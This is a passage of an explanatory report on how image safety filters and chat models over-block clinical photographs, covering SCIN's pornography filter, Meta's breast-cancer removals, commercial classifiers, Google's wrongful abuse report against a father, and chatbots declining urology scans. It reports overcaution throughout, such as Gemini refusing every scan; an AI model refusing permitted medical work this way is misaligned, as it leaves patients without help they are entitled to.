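| Possible children or pornography | 331 | 5,033 |

The two safety steps together removed 331 of 5,364 submissions, or 6.2%. The paper's text gives only this combined figure, not the number removed by the pornography filter alone.

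Some of the removals were presumably correct, so the 6.2% is not a false positive rate. A submission could contain a pornographic picture alongside a genuine one, and a genuine picture of a rash could show a child. But few of the 331 removed submissions are likely to have been pranks, because they came from the 5,631 left after the first step, which Ward and colleagues describe as containing genuine images of skin conditions. When the pornography filter removed an adult's submission, it probably removed a real picture of a skin condition in most cases. The researchers may have been content to leave a genital close-up out of a public collection, but a chat service that blocked the same picture would be failing a patient.

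The filter scored individual pictures, but the paper's 331 are submissions, which averaged about two pictures each. If one flagged picture was enough to remove a submission, and pictures were flagged independently of each other, a flag rate of about 3% per picture would produce the 6.2%. If the researchers deleted only the flagged pictures, some released submissions may have lost pictures without being counted in the 331.

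### What the total could hide

Neither the text nor the supplementary tables report removals by skin tone or body part. The researchers could not have used the dermatologists' skin type ratings to count them, because the dermatologists saw only the submissions that were not removed. For the removed submissions, the researchers had at most the contributor's own answer about how their skin reacts to the sun, and only about half of the contributors in the released collection gave one.

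These three invented scenarios show how removal rates could differ by skin tone and still produce the same total of 331 removals. Each assumes that 15% of the 5,364 submissions, or 805, showed darker skin.

| Scenario | Darker skin removed | Lighter skin removed | Darker share of released collection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Darker skin removed more often | 97 (12%) | 234 (5%) | 14.1% |
| Equal rates | 50 (6%) | 281 (6%) | 15.0% |
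| Lighter skin removed more often | 16 (2%) | 315 (7%) | 15.7% |

In the top row, the filter removes darker-skinned contributors more than twice as often as lighter-skinned ones, yet the released collection has almost the same composition as in the other two rows. We therefore can't tell from SCIN's composition what the filter did. The method used to measure skin tone has a far larger effect on the collection's apparent composition. By the contributors' own answers, 16.4% of the released collection has skin type V or VI, but by the dermatologists' estimates only 5.8% does.

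The same applies to body parts. *SCIN*, Google's announcement of the release (Rao, 2024), describes pictures "across various skin tones and body parts". That description would still be true if a filter had removed half of the groin pictures. A large difference in removal rates is also most likely between body regions, because a nudity classifier is more likely to flag a groin than a forearm. If the mix of skin tones varied by body region, that alone could make removal rates differ by skin tone.

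### Why tests on a cleaned collection understate over-blocking

SCIN lacks the pictures that Google's filter wrongly removed, which are the ones another filter is most likely to get wrong too. It is otherwise an obvious choice for testing image safety filters on clinical photographs, because it is public, patients took the pictures themselves, and most submissions come with skin-tone labels.

Suppose that the original collection had 1,000 legitimate photographs and the old filter removed 60 of them. A new filter would also wrongly flag 60, of which 40 are the same pictures. Its true false positive rate is 6%. On the 940 photographs that remain, it flags only 20, so a tester would measure 2.1%. In general,

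`measured rate = (r − b) / (1 − f)`

where r is the share of the original photographs that the new filter wrongly flags, f is the share that the old filter removed, and b is the share that both flag.

The size of the bias depends on b. If the two filters make the same mistakes, the measured rate is zero, however bad the new filter is. If their mistakes are unrelated, b equals r times f and the measured rate is correct. Real filters probably share some of their mistakes, because bare buttocks and genitals are hard for any nudity classifier. The bias should be largest for a filter related to SafeSearch, including any that Google uses in its own products.

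Cleaning the collection can also shrink a skin-tone gap. If the old and new filters each wrongly flag 12% of darker-skin photographs and 5% of lighter-skin ones, and two-thirds of the mistakes in each group are shared, a test of the new filter on the cleaned collection would show rates of about 4.5% and 1.8%. The gap would fall from 7 percentage points to less than 3. If only the old filter had a gap, the test could show a gap in the opposite direction.

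A test on SCIN would still be useful if it found many wrongful flags. Each one would be a real error, and restoring the missing pictures could only add to the count. A low rate would be much weaker evidence, because the pornography filter may already have removed the pictures most likely to be flagged.

Researchers already use SCIN to test how well chat models diagnose skin conditions, but not how often they block photographs. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) gave 78 SCIN cases to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They started with the 716 released cases that three dermatologists had reviewed, kept the 318 that all three considered clear enough to judge, and then kept only those where they could match each diagnosis to the dermatologist who gave it. Even if every model answered every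 case, this would be weak evidence of how often the same services block patients' photographs, because these pictures had already passed a pornography filter and a check for clarity.

Results on SCIN may not carry over to other clinical pictures, even for diagnosis. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?*, found that GPT-4.1 had the right diagnosis among its top three for 48.6% of the SCIN cases they sampled but only 24.7% of hospital cases when given only the images. Google's filter is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap, because the hospital cases were much more often severe. But severe cases are more likely to show open wounds, so a graphic-content filter could easily perform better on SCIN than on hospital images.

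The missing pictures also matter for training. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) used SCIN to train a diagnostic model, and a developer might use SCIN to teach a nudity classifier to accept medical photographs. The classifier would learn from many photographs of rashes on arms and legs, but not from the pictures that an earlier filter had mistaken for pornography.

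### Why Google had good reasons to filter

The main reason to filter the pictures is that Google could not undo their release. Google told contributors that anyone, including companies, could download the pictures, and that it could not delete a picture later because it would no longer know whose it was. It also said it would check pictures for "sensitive content", so a contributor might reasonably have expected that an explicit picture would not appear online, even if they had sent it by mistake. Wrongly publishing a picture could harm a person for years, which is worse than researchers losing one useful example.

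The argument is even stronger for children. Only adults could take part, and Google asked them not to send pictures of anyone else, but a parent could easily have ignored this. A child cannot consent to the permanent release of a nude photograph, even a medical one, and someone could misuse it. Jasper notes that US law also requires Google to report child sexual abuse material. It makes sense to set a low threshold for removing images that may show children, even if the filter wrongly removes many photographs.

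These arguments justify keeping doubtful pictures out of a public collection, but software need not make the final decision. Contractors had already looked at every picture, and the 331 submissions would have contained only about 700. Counts of the removed submissions could also be published without releasing any of the photographs. If the removed contributors answered the optional questions as often as the others, about 165 of them gave a skin type and about 270 a body part. That would be enough to detect a gap as large as 12% against 5%.

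## Breast and genital photographs flagged as nudity

Google did not publish how many groin or breast pictures its filter removed from SCIN. The best records of individual errors on these body parts come from social networks. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has repeatedly removed health posts about breasts and genitals that its own rules allowed. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, has published details of these removals. Its cases show that such errors have continued for years, but not how common they are.

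### A breast cancer post that the rules allowed

In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink picture for breast cancer awareness month, containing eight photographs of symptoms with captions such as "ripples", "clusters" and "wounds". Five showed uncovered female nipples, and in the other three the nipples were out of shot or covered by a hand. A classifier trained to identify nudity in photographs detected and removed the post with no person involved, according to the Oversight Board's January 2021 decision, *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*.

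Facebook's written rules, which also applied to Instagram, allowed the post. They banned uncovered female nipples except in health-related situations, and listed breast cancer awareness as an example. Meta, then called Facebook, agreed that the removal was a mistake. Instagram's own guidelines, the only ones cited in the removal notice, were less clear. They allowed photographs of mastectomy scars and breastfeeding but did not mention breast cancer awareness, so a user who looked them up could easily have concluded that the classifier was right.

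A policy exception for medical nudity protects a picture only if the classifier recognises that the picture is medical. A photograph of a rash on a forearm doesn't depend on the exception because it shows no nudity. In the Brazilian post, the classifier correctly detected nipples, but it also needed to recognise the medical purpose. If a classifier detects every uncovered nipple but recognises a medical purpose in only 80% of medical pictures that show one, it will block one in five of those pictures, even if the written policy allows them all.

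The user appealed, but Meta didn't restore the post until early December, after the Board had selected the case and the awareness month was over. Meta then asked the Board to drop the case because the post was back online. It also argued that the Board should consider the outcome, not whether software or a person made the decision. The Board rejected the request and objected to enforcement that relied on software alone.

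### Two explanations for the error

The Board blamed the software for missing the words "Breast Cancer", written in Portuguese at the top of the picture. Meta disputed this in its February 2021 reply, *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity*. It said people had mentioned "breast cancer" or "cervix cancer" to get forbidden pictures past its systems, so it could not exempt every post with those words. It added that breast cancer posts were very rare compared with nudity that broke the rules, so the classifier had few examples to learn from.

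The Oversight Board repeated its own explanation in 2024 in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a system can detect the words and still give them too little weight. Outsiders can't check which account is more accurate because the classifier is private.

Because medical posts are rare, a classifier can also pass an accuracy test while wrongly removing all of them. Meta typically lets software remove posts on its own once it is at least as accurate as human reviewers. In a hypothetical test of 10,000 pictures with visible nipples, 9,950 are ordinary nudity and 50 are medical. A classifier that removes every picture is 99.5% accurate, although it gets all 50 medical pictures wrong. Reviewers who make mistakes on 1% of each kind are 99% accurate, but they would wrongly remove less than one medical picture on average.

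Reading text in pictures more accurately would do little to help someone who asks a chat model about a rash on her breast, because her photograph probably contains no words. The medical context is in her typed question, which a filter that checks only the image doesn't receive. A filter that also considered the question would have the same problem with evasion as Meta, since anyone can add "is this a rash?" to a pornographic picture.

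### What Meta changed and what it reported

The Board recommended that Meta improve its detection of text in images, tell users when software had made a decision, and let them appeal to a person. It also asked for an internal audit that would continuously check a representative sample of automatic removals.

Meta reported that it improved Instagram's recognition of breast cancer context in text in July 2021. It also introduced a new image classifier for health content. The published figures for the effect of these changes are hard to reconcile:

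- Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, updated in February 2025, credits the text changes with sending an extra 2,500 posts to human review between 25 February and 27 March 2023. Meta would previously have removed them.
- The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) gives a figure of 1,000 for the period from 21 March to 18 April 2023.
- The Oversight Board's *Educational posts about ovulation* (2023) gives 3,500 over 30 days.

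The largest figure looks like the sum of the other two. If so, it covers more than seven weeks, not 30 days. All three count posts sent to a reviewer. They don't measure how many of those posts the reviewers allowed, or how many medical posts the classifier still removed without review.

The audit could have provided some of this information. Meta said it already did this work but published nothing to show it, and by 2025 the Board considered that Meta had not addressed the recommendation. An audit could still miss the problem if it sampled removals purely at random. If medical posts made up one in 1,000 automatic nudity removals, a sample of 2,000 would contain about two. The auditors would have to draw a separate, larger sample of medical posts.

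An audit of removals alone also can't produce a false positive rate. Suppose Meta removes 10,000 posts and 200 of them are medical posts that it should have allowed, so 2% of the removals are mistakes. If users had uploaded 20,000 medical posts, the classifier would have wrongly removed 1% of them, but if they had uploaded 250, it would have removed 80%. The auditors would also need to sample posts that the classifier let through.

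### Later removals of health posts

Other health posts met the same fate, among them those in the Oversight Board's *Breast Self-Exam* and the Oversight Board's *Testicular Cancer Self-Check Infographics*.

| Posted | Subject | What the post showed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2014 | Breast self-examination | An animated video with a bare breast |
| April 2019 | Testicular self-examination | Drawings of a man examining his testicles |
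| March 2023 | Ovulation, two posts | A photograph of four types of cervical mucus, and a video of vaginal discharge on someone's fingers |
| October and November 2024 | Breast cancer, 15 posts | Illustrations of symptoms (six posts), mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos (five), and other pictures with visible nipples (four) |

Meta restored all 19 posts and admitted that removing them was wrong, most recently in its *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025). The fifteen posts from 2024 came from users in eleven countries and date from more than three years after Meta improved its text detection, so the changes did not eliminate the errors, although they may well have made them rarer.

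These cases are weaker evidence about classifiers than the Brazilian one. Automated systems had reported the two ovulation posts, but the Board does not say whether software or a person made the final decision on any of the 19. It also could not establish why Meta removed the self-examination video nine years after its publication, or the testicular drawings after five. The Board issues this kind of short decision only when Meta has reversed itself, so all 19 cases were selected because they were errors and cannot be used to estimate an error rate.

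The drawings and the mucus images contain little or no bare skin of the kind that nudity filters look for, so the subject itself may have been enough to trigger their removal. The caption on the testicular drawings is another possible cause, since it asked readers whether they had given their "balls a squeeze this month". A close-up of a genital sore could presumably be removed too, even if it showed so little of the body that a person would struggle to identify the part.

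Meta changed the rule again on 14 May 2025. According to the Oversight Board's *Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025), pictures showing female nipples in a medical or health context can now stay online with a sensitive-content warning label. A label is a much milder penalty than removal, but Meta's software or reviewers must still recognise the medical context to apply one.

### One breast examination and three commercial classifiers

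Like Meta's software, image classifiers that Google, Microsoft and Amazon sold to other companies have flagged medical pictures of breasts. For The Guardian's *'There is no standard'* (2023), journalists tested these classifiers on photographs that included clinical breast examinations from the US National Cancer Institute. The news site Al Bawaba reported that Google's classifier gave one of the examination pictures its highest score for raciness, Microsoft's was 82% confident that it was "explicitly sexual in nature", and Amazon's classed it as "explicit nudity".

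Three separately developed products all rated the same medical picture as sexual or explicit, so the problem was not limited to one company's training data. This is only one image, though, and journalists looking for a story had reason to report a striking one.

The three results measure different things. Amazon's nudity label is defensible if the picture shows a bare breast, even in a clinic. Microsoft's label is harder to defend because a medical examination is not sexual. Google's raciness score is separate from the adult score that SCIN's filter presumably used, so the picture might have passed a filter based on the adult score alone.

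Whether a customer's app would have blocked the picture depends on the app's settings. An app using Microsoft's classifier would have blocked it at a threshold of 80% but not at 90%. The test dates from February 2023, and the companies may have retrained their classifiers since.

### A child's groin photographed for a doctor

In August 2022, the New York Times reported on a San Francisco father, identified only as Mark, whose young son had developed a genital infection in February 2021. The consultation was online because of the pandemic, and a nurse asked the family for photographs beforehand. According to PetaPixel's *Google Flags Photos of Father’s Sick Son as Child Abuse, Informs Police* (2022), the pictures were copied to Google's cloud, and Google flagged them as child sexual abuse material and reported Mark.

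The police investigated Mark and found that no crime had occurred. He sent Google the document clearing him, but Google rejected his appeal and kept his account closed, even after the newspaper contacted the company. The Daily Beast's *Google Brought Cops Down on Dad Who Took Medical Pics* reports that he lost nearly a decade of his digital life, including his contacts, emails, photographs and phone plan. EFF, a US digital rights group, says Google's employees looked through his whole collection of family photographs. Google accused a second father, in Houston, within a day of accusing Mark. He had also photographed his child's infection for medical staff, and the police cleared him too.

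Companies look for abuse material by comparing files with digital fingerprints of known abuse images and by using classifiers to assess new pictures. Mark had just taken his photographs, so the flag more likely came from a classifier.

Nobody outside Google knows how often this happens. IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022) states that in 2021 Google filed more than 600,000 reports and disabled more than 270,000 accounts. As an illustration, if one in 1,000 of the disabled accounts had belonged to an innocent parent, about 270 families would have had an experience like Mark's. The true share could be much lower or higher. EFF notes that LinkedIn reported 75 accounts to EU authorities in the second half of 2021 and later confirmed abuse material in only 31 cases. But LinkedIn had matched those files against known images, so its figures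 are weak evidence about classifiers that assess new images.

### Why providers accept more errors with pictures of children

When a nudity filter wrongly flags an adult's rash, the patient typically sees a warning and can ask a doctor instead. Police investigated Mark, strangers looked at his family photographs, and he lost access to services he used every day. An error in this category therefore harms the user far more.

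Providers still have reason to accept more such errors. If a child abuse image goes undetected, the abuse may continue and the image may spread. Even the Oversight Board, which criticised automatic removal in the breast cancer case, accepted that software may need to remove child abuse images quickly to prevent irreparable harm. It wanted users to be able to appeal afterwards.

A simple calculation shows how these reasons lower the threshold. Let p be the probability that a picture shows abuse, M the harm of missing an abuse image and W the harm of a wrongful flag. Flagging the picture causes less expected harm than letting it through if

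`p > W / (W + M)`

If flagging an innocent picture is as harmful as missing an abuse image, the provider should flag pictures that are more than 50% likely to show abuse. If missing an abuse image is 99 times as harmful as flagging an innocent picture, the threshold drops to 1%. The provider would then flag a picture that is 95% likely to be innocent.

The result depends on what happens after a flag. If the picture only goes to a trained reviewer, W is small and a low threshold is easy to justify. If the flag closes an account or starts a police investigation, W is much larger, and the provider should require much stronger evidence. In Mark's case, Google's human reviewers did not prevent the report, and the appeal did not correct it.

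Chat services now run similar checks. Google gives no error rate for the check it applies to the Claude models it hosts, so a developer building a service for parents can't tell how many pictures of nappy rash the check would block.

### Evidence from chat models since 2025

No published study appears to have tested a chat model on clinical photographs of breasts or genitals.

Two studies of other kinds of images confirm that chat models block nudity. One of them, *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), asked models to predict how pictures would make viewers feel. GPT-4.1 blocked only pictures with erotic scenes, nudity or exposed intimate body parts, all from one standard set of emotional photographs. Gemini 2.5 Flash also blocked the sexually explicit pictures, along with pictures of severe violence and gore. The descriptions of the blocked pictures don't mention medical examinations, so the study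 doesn't show whether either model would allow nudity in that context.

The other study, *GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels*, found that a newer model could be stricter than its predecessor. GPT-4 Turbo rated every video it received, but GPT-4.1 refused to rate scenes with sexual material. On still images, GPT-4.1 and an older model both failed to rate some pictures with sex and blood. A patient's photograph that passed in 2024 might therefore have failed in 2025. The reverse is also possible, since a model with better image understanding may be better at recognising medical photographs.

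*An Exploratory Study* gave chatbots 16 urology images in May 2025, and Gemini declined all of them. The images were medical scans, not photographs of skin, so the result is not direct evidence about genital photographs. Because Gemini declined every image, the result also provides no evidence that it treats some parts of the body differently from others.

### Body region and skin tone

The cases make it very plausible that filters make more errors on some body regions, although none compares a breast or groin with a forearm under the same filter. Part of the difference comes from the rules. Meta restricts female nipples, genitals and close-ups of bare buttocks, so a medical picture of these areas is allowed only under an exception.

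Meta also treats female and male nipples differently. If a man and a woman photograph the same eczema around a nipple, only the woman's picture needs the medical exception. The Board expected inaccurate software to affect women disproportionately for this reason. This gap comes from the policy, and it would add to any tendency of the classifier itself to flag women more, as the classifiers did on everyday photographs. The gap could also matter medically, because Paget's disease, a rare form of breast cancer, can look like eczema of the nipple. Cropping out the nipple would remove the part the doctor needs to see.

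Skin tone wasn't measured in any of these cases. The Board recorded where users lived and what their pictures showed, but a post from Brazil or Guyana could show skin of any colour. The reports on Mark and the National Cancer Institute picture don't compare skin tones either.

The closest case concerns ethnicity rather than skin tone. In July 2024, Meta's nudity classifier removed a photograph of two bare-chested Himba women from Namibia, and a human reviewer confirmed the decision. The Board overturned it in 2025. Unlike the breast cancer post, this photograph broke the published rule, which had no exception for Indigenous customs. The case shows that a nudity policy can disadvantage an ethnic group even when the classifier makes no error, but not whether the classifier treats dark skin differently, because there was no comparison with lighter-skinned women. Himba custom also includes body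 paint, so the colour in a photograph may not be that of the skin.

Body region could also hide a skin-tone gap. If a filter flags almost every genital photograph, a study of those photographs would find similar rates for all skin tones. The same filter might still flag some skin tones more often in photographs of the inner thigh or upper chest, where it flags only some pictures.

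## Skin lesions classed as graphic content

A close-up of an ulcer on the shin shows no nudity, but a filter may flag it as gore. *SafeVision*, a 2025 paper, describes a filter that judges images against a written policy. The researchers tested it on 2,863 images in 15 categories, two of which have definitions that would require it to flag the ulcer. The "grotesque" category includes ugly scars, bodies damaged by accidents, and body lesions such as deformities and "wound decay". The "shocking" category includes "disturbing medical procedures or conditions". Neither definition exempts medical images, so a filter that flagged the ulcer would be applying the policy correctly.

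These definitions come from a test set. The filter's default policy has ten categories and includes neither of these two. Its violence category does cover images of injuries, so it could apply to a burn. Customers can also write their own policy.

The grotesque definition includes images that cause "cycloplegia", a paralysis of the eye's focusing muscle, which looking at a picture doesn't cause. If the word is a mistranslation of trypophobia, a discomfort at clusters of small holes or bumps, the category could include clustered blisters.

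### Errors of definition and errors of recognition

A filter can wrongly block a patient's photograph because the policy, as written, prohibits it. It can also block a photograph that the policy allows because it mistakes it for something else, for example when it takes a surgical wound for a stab wound.

Accuracy tests usually count only errors of recognition. If a filter flags 90 of 100 photographs of infected ulcers, a test using the grotesque definition would count 90 correct detections, but for patients who want advice about their ulcers, all 90 are false positives. The SafeVision filter wrongly flagged 3.3% of the harmless images in the test set, compared with 22% for GPT-4o. Neither rate would include flagged ulcers, because the test set would count an ulcer as harmful. Grotesque is the test set's largest harmful category, with 349 images, though it also covers hangings and animal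 corpses.

A company can correct an error of definition by rewriting the policy, if the filter follows the new text. The researchers trained SafeVision partly on examples from which they had deleted the relevant category, to teach the model not to apply a rule that had been removed.

Exceptions seem to be harder for models to follow. *LlavaGuard* (2024), which describes an earlier filter of the same type, reports that vision-language models often struggled when a policy declared a category acceptable. Even when the researchers used a model just to write explanations for training their own filter, its output became inconsistent in such cases if it was given the full policy. They reported that the trained filter adjusted its ratings to the policy much better. Models have improved since 2024, but adding "except medical images" to a policy may still not be enough to stop a filter from flagging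 them.

The boundary between the two kinds of error can be unclear, because people disagree about which images are unsafe. Three members of Qu and colleagues' team labelled 12,932 pictures for UnsafeBench as safe, unsafe or impossible to judge, and their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.47). *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), a paper on another image filter, relabelled an existing dataset under its own policy, and some pictures originally labelled as violence no longer counted as violations.

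Some definitions also come from services with a different purpose. Qu and colleagues took their categories from OpenAI's policy for its image generator, DALL·E. One category is public and personal health. In the wording that SafeVision reproduces, it covers the diagnosis and treatment of diseases and "people experiencing health ailments", which would include every clinical photograph. This could make sense for preventing an image generator from producing fake medical pictures, but not for a service that answers questions about people's skin. OpenAI revised the policy in January 2024.

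Rules against gore mainly protect people who come across a picture unexpectedly. A patient has already seen her own ulcer, so blocking her upload doesn't protect her from it. A chat service still has some reason to check for gore, since a user might upload a picture of a real victim to mock them. But that risk is a much stronger reason to check what the user asks for than to ban pictures of wounds.

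### Medical exceptions in written policies

In its violence category, Microsoft rates wounds and scars as safe, "light injury" as low, and graphic injuries as high. It doesn't explain where a wound becomes a graphic injury. In its self-harm category, it rates accidental injuries as safe but scars as low.

A low rating doesn't trigger the default filter, so a scar should pass. But Microsoft's documentation mistakenly describes the most restrictive setting, which flags everything from low severity upwards, as the "least restrictive". A clinic that chose that setting to avoid wrongful flags would get more of them.

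The moderation company Hive classifies injuries largely by visible blood. Hive's *Visual Moderation* lists a major bleeding wound as "very bloody" and small cuts, stitches and scar tissue as "a little bloody". The blood classes generally exclude injuries without blood. Blood in a medical or laboratory setting falls into a separate class, with test tubes, transfusion bags and dialysis machines as examples. Customers choose which classes to block, so a dermatology app could allow all of them. The sexual-content section of *Visual Moderation* has a class for realistic nudity that excludes medical diagrams but not photographs of patients.

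Sightengine, a competitor, counts open wounds as very bloody but excludes blood tests, donations and transfusions. However, its *Detect Violence in Images and Videos at scale* lists "disturbing medical imagery" among the gore the service detects. The two pages are consistent if the exception covers bags of blood but not patients' wounds.

Adobe lists anatomy diagrams and medical resources as exceptions to its rules on violence and gore. Meta's *Violent and Graphic Content* policy exempts medical images from a ban on sadistic comments, giving the example of a picture of professionals performing surgery. The LlavaGuard prompt in *FlowGuard* (2026) allows "educational, documentary, or historical discussion" of violence but does not mention medicine.

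The specific examples are diagrams, surgeons and equipment, and none is a phone picture of a sore taken at home. A filter that relied on gloves, rulers or surgical drapes to identify medical images would therefore make more mistakes with pictures from patients who had not yet managed to see a doctor, who are the people most likely to ask a chat model.

The best evidence that an image is medical is often its context, such as the app it was uploaded to. Unlike the operator of a general chat service, the developer of a dermatology app knows that nearly all uploads are medical. Microsoft lets customers with supported uses request a custom filter.

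A policy's overall strictness is a poor guide to how it treats lesions. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* uses five test policies written by Gemini, ranging from permissive to extreme. The second most permissive bans shocking images of severe injury unless they have a journalistic, educational, scientific or artistic context. The next one is stricter overall but has no general rule against gore. The strictest has no such rule either, but it bans bare legs, so a photograph of an ulcer on the shin would break it by showing a bare leg.

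### What two provider filters blocked

*Visual Affect Analysis*, the study of emotional pictures, tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,676 pictures from three collections in October 2025 and reported how many were blocked.

| Collection | Pictures | Blocked by GPT-4.1 | Blocked by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International Affective Picture System | 692 | 34 (4.9%) | 58 (8.4%) |
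| Nencki Affective Picture System | 504 | 0 | 15 (3.0%) |
| Library of AI-Generated Affective Images | 480 | 0 | 15 (3.1%) |
| Total | 1,676 | 34 (2.0%) | 88 (5.3%) |

GPT-4.1 blocked only nudity and sexual images. Gemini 2.5 Flash also blocked gore, including mutilation, corpses, exposed entrails, severe cuts to the face and body, and injured and dead animals. The researchers don't say how many images showed each subject. If Gemini blocked all 34 pictures that GPT-4.1 did, the other 54 it blocked were probably mostly gore.

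The severe cuts are the closest of these to skin lesions, since deep cuts and ulcers both expose raw tissue. But none of the blocked pictures is described as showing skin disease, and many showed death or mutilation, unlike a photograph of an ulcer. The study makes it plausible that Gemini 2.5 Flash would have blocked some photographs of severe wounds in 2025, but we can't estimate from it how many clinical photographs the model would have blocked.

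The result also went out of date within months. In later tests, which the researchers date to March 2026, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash blocked none of the pictures, including the 88 that Gemini 2.5 Flash had blocked. The researchers tested the models through the companies' programming interfaces, so an app built on the same models could still add a stricter filter.

### Which lesions are likeliest to be flagged

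No published study appears to report how often graphic-content filters flag particular skin diseases. The evidence is mainly written definitions, the cuts that Gemini blocked, and the photographs of genital gangrene tagged as gruesome in the white paper on medical imaging. The table is therefore an inference that applies three sets of definitions to invented photographs and assumes the filter recognises each photograph correctly.

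| Photograph | SafeVision's test set | Hive's blood classes | Microsoft's violence category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infected ulcer, not bleeding | grotesque | no blood | safe, as a wound |
| Bleeding skin tumour | grotesque | a little or very bloody | safe, unless it counts as a graphic injury |
| Fresh burn without blood | grotesque | no blood | safe or low, unless it counts as a graphic injury |
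| Raw skin after blisters burst | probably grotesque | no blood, unless it bleeds | safe, as a wound |
| Healed surgical scar | grotesque if "ugly" | a little bloody | safe |
| Flat patch of eczema | probably normal | no blood | probably safe |

Ulcers, burns, bleeding tumours and blistering diseases are the most likely to be flagged because they can expose raw tissue or blood. Moles, mild acne, flat rashes and vitiligo (patches of lost skin colour) are much less likely to be mistaken for gore.

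The diagnosis alone may not predict the result, though. A blister that looks harmless when closed can look like a burn after it bursts. Scratching could move eczema from the last row of the table to a bloody class. A study of filters would need to record whether the skin in each photograph was broken, wet or bleeding, as well as the disease.

Scratch marks could also trigger a self-harm filter. Hive's self-harm class excludes surgical scars and burn marks unless there is further evidence of self-harm, but the signs it uses to identify self-inflicted cuts include their location, number and direction. Parallel scratch marks on the forearm of someone with severe itching might fit that pattern. Even a person could find this error hard to avoid, because the cause of a mark isn't always visible.

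### How lesion type could produce a skin-tone difference

Colour might affect a filter's decision even when the skin is unbroken. The wrongful flags on red tones that Dolfik reported came from a widely used open nudity classifier. Its developer, Falcons.ai, acknowledged a problem with flesh tones but gave no error rate. A graphic-content filter could plausibly have a similar weakness, since blood and most of the wounds in its training pictures are red.

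If so, the filter might flag photographs of inflamed skin less often when the skin is dark, because the inflammation looks less red. This difference should shrink once a lesion bleeds, because blood is red on everyone. A filter that responds to contrast might even flag photographs of darker-skinned patients more often, because raw pink tissue stands out more against dark skin.

A second possible cause is that diseases are photographed at different stages in different groups. If darker-skinned patients tend to be diagnosed later, for example because doctors overlook early redness or because care is harder to reach, their photographs will more often show ulcers and bleeding. Suppose a filter flags 20% of photographs with broken skin and 2% of the others, whatever the skin tone. If 10% of lighter-skin photographs and 30% of darker-skin ones show broken skin, the filter will flag 3.8% of the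 first group and 7.4% of the second.

Both explanations are hypotheses, and nobody appears to have tested either on a safety filter. If both are correct, their effects could mask each other. In the next example, the same filter is too sensitive to redness and flags 6% of photographs of unbroken lighter skin.

| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs with broken skin | 10% | 30% |
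| Flagged when the skin is broken | 20% | 20% |
| Flagged when the skin is unbroken | 6% | 2% |
| Flagged overall | 7.4% | 7.4% |

Photographs of lighter and darker skin are flagged at the same overall rate, but photographs of unbroken rashes are three times as likely to be flagged on lighter skin as on darker skin. A study that reported flags only by skin tone would miss this difference.

Comparing skin tones within the same diagnosis and stage would separate the two explanations. If a gap disappears when broken and unbroken skin are counted separately, disease stage probably caused it. If a gap remains among unbroken rashes, redness could explain it, as could differences in lighting or framing.

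A tester could check the redness hypothesis more directly by reducing the redness of the rash in each photograph, leaving the rest unchanged, and running the filter on both versions. A drop in flags would support the hypothesis, especially if it was larger for lighter skin, where there is more redness to remove. Editing can itself affect a classifier's output, so the comparison would also need a version with an equally large colour change in another direction.

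## Chat models that decline medical images

Some chatbots have declined medical images that show neither bare skin nor a wound. *An Exploratory Study*, published in October 2026, reports how four chatbots responded in May 2025 to 16 urology scans (four each of X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI). ChatGPT-4o and Grok 2 interpreted all 16, Microsoft's Copilot declined four, and Gemini 1.5 declined every one. All the refusals were content-policy messages.

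A nudity classifier should have found little to flag in these scans. Copilot's refusals don't fit a ban on sexual anatomy either. It declined ultrasounds of a kidney stone, a swollen kidney and a normal bladder, along with an MRI of a kidney mass, but it interpreted an ultrasound of a hydrocele (fluid around a testicle) and an MRI of the prostate. Three of the four declined images were ultrasounds, so the image's appearance may have mattered more than the organ, but four cases are too few to be sure.

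The refusals were probably not random, because both chatbots declined the same scans again when the researchers resubmitted every scan with a red arrow pointing to the main finding. The researchers used the public websites, which don't show the codes that developers see, so it is unknown whether a provider filter or the model itself produced the messages. They also didn't record the exact versions, and all four models are now several generations old.

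### How scoring refusals changed the result

One researcher graded each interpretation from 1 (completely incorrect) to 5. The main comparison used only the 12 scans that ChatGPT, Grok and Copilot all interpreted. A second analysis used all 16 scans and gave each refusal a score of 1. The averages below come from the published scores for each scan.

| | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
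| No arrow, 12 scans | 4.0 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| No arrow, all 16 scans | 4.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| With arrow, 12 scans | 4.1 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| With arrow, all 16 scans | 4.3 | 2.6 | 1.7 |

With the arrow, the three sets of chatbot scores did not differ detectably on the 12 shared scans when refusals were left out (P = 0.15), but they did when refusals counted as failures (P = 0.007). Neither analysis included Gemini, the chatbot that refused most.

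The first analysis estimates how well a chatbot reads the scans it accepts, and the second estimates how useful it is to someone who needs an answer. Scoring a refusal as 1 is also debatable, because a confident wrong diagnosis could harm a patient more than no diagnosis.

### Refusals in tests on skin photographs

Dermatology evaluations mostly measure diagnostic accuracy, and few count refusals. *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types* (Housley, Samia and Motaparthi, 2025) used part of Diverse Dermatology Images, a public collection of 656 photographs of biopsied lesions from Stanford's clinics. *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues, 2026) used the whole collection to test whether stating the patient's skin type in the prompt helps. *Evaluation of multimodal large language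 models for psoriasis diagnosis* (Boostani, Gisondi and colleagues, 2026) compared four models on psoriasis and conditions that resemble it. The table also includes the Yale-led study by Jiang and colleagues, which compared public collections with hospital cases.

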